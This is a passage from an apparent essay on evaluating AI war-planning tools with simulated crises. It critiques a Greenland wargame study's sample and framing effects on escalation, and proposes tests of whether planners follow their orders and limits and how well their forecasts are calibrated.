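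Another problem is that the main sample may include games that no real model played. Its 77,137 moves match the total for all 2,572 English-language games, minus 23 excluded moves, and Adl and Williams's own check labels 317 of those games as the output of a mock program. If the sample includes them, about one game in eight provides no evidence of how the models behave.

The games are more useful for testing how framing affects the models' choices. Models chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time under the basic description of the dispute, and 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. The rate was 10.9% when the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. All eight models escalated more under the coercion prompt, though Claude's rate rose only slightly. A briefing officer's choice of words could therefore change a planner's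 recommendations without adding any information about the leaders' aims.

### What to test in a planner

Simulated crises are a good way to check how a planner responds to its orders. In the example of the seized province, designers could run the same crisis under three different orders (to restore the border, to force a settlement, and to remove the hostile government) and also with no stated aim. If the plans hardly differed, the planner would be ignoring its orders. Designers could then add a limit, such as a ban on striking the enemy's capital, and check whether every plan respected it.

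They could also test consistency by repeating a crisis many times and rewording the briefing. Suppose that, without a stated aim, the planner pursues restoration in 60 runs out of 100, a settlement in 30 and removal in 10. These figures show how often the planner chooses each aim when none is stated, not how likely the leaders are to want it. Software that reported them as probabilities of what the leaders want would give officers a false measure of confidence.

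Forecasts within a game are easy to score if the planner gives percentages instead of "high" or "low". Designers should score turns near a deadline separately, because the worst errors in Payne's study occurred on those turns. Good results would show that the planner can predict the players in that game, and nothing more if those players are language models.

Games between models cannot show whether the aims a planner attributes to its leaders are really theirs, because no leader makes a choice in them. To test this, the leaders themselves would have to play, and the planner would record before each decision which option it expected them to choose and how confident it was. If the choices are independent, 30 of them would usually be enough to expose serious overconfidence. A planner that is right 97% of the time would predict at least 28 of the 30 correctly in about 94% of such tests, while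 one that is right 80% of the time would do so in only about 4%.
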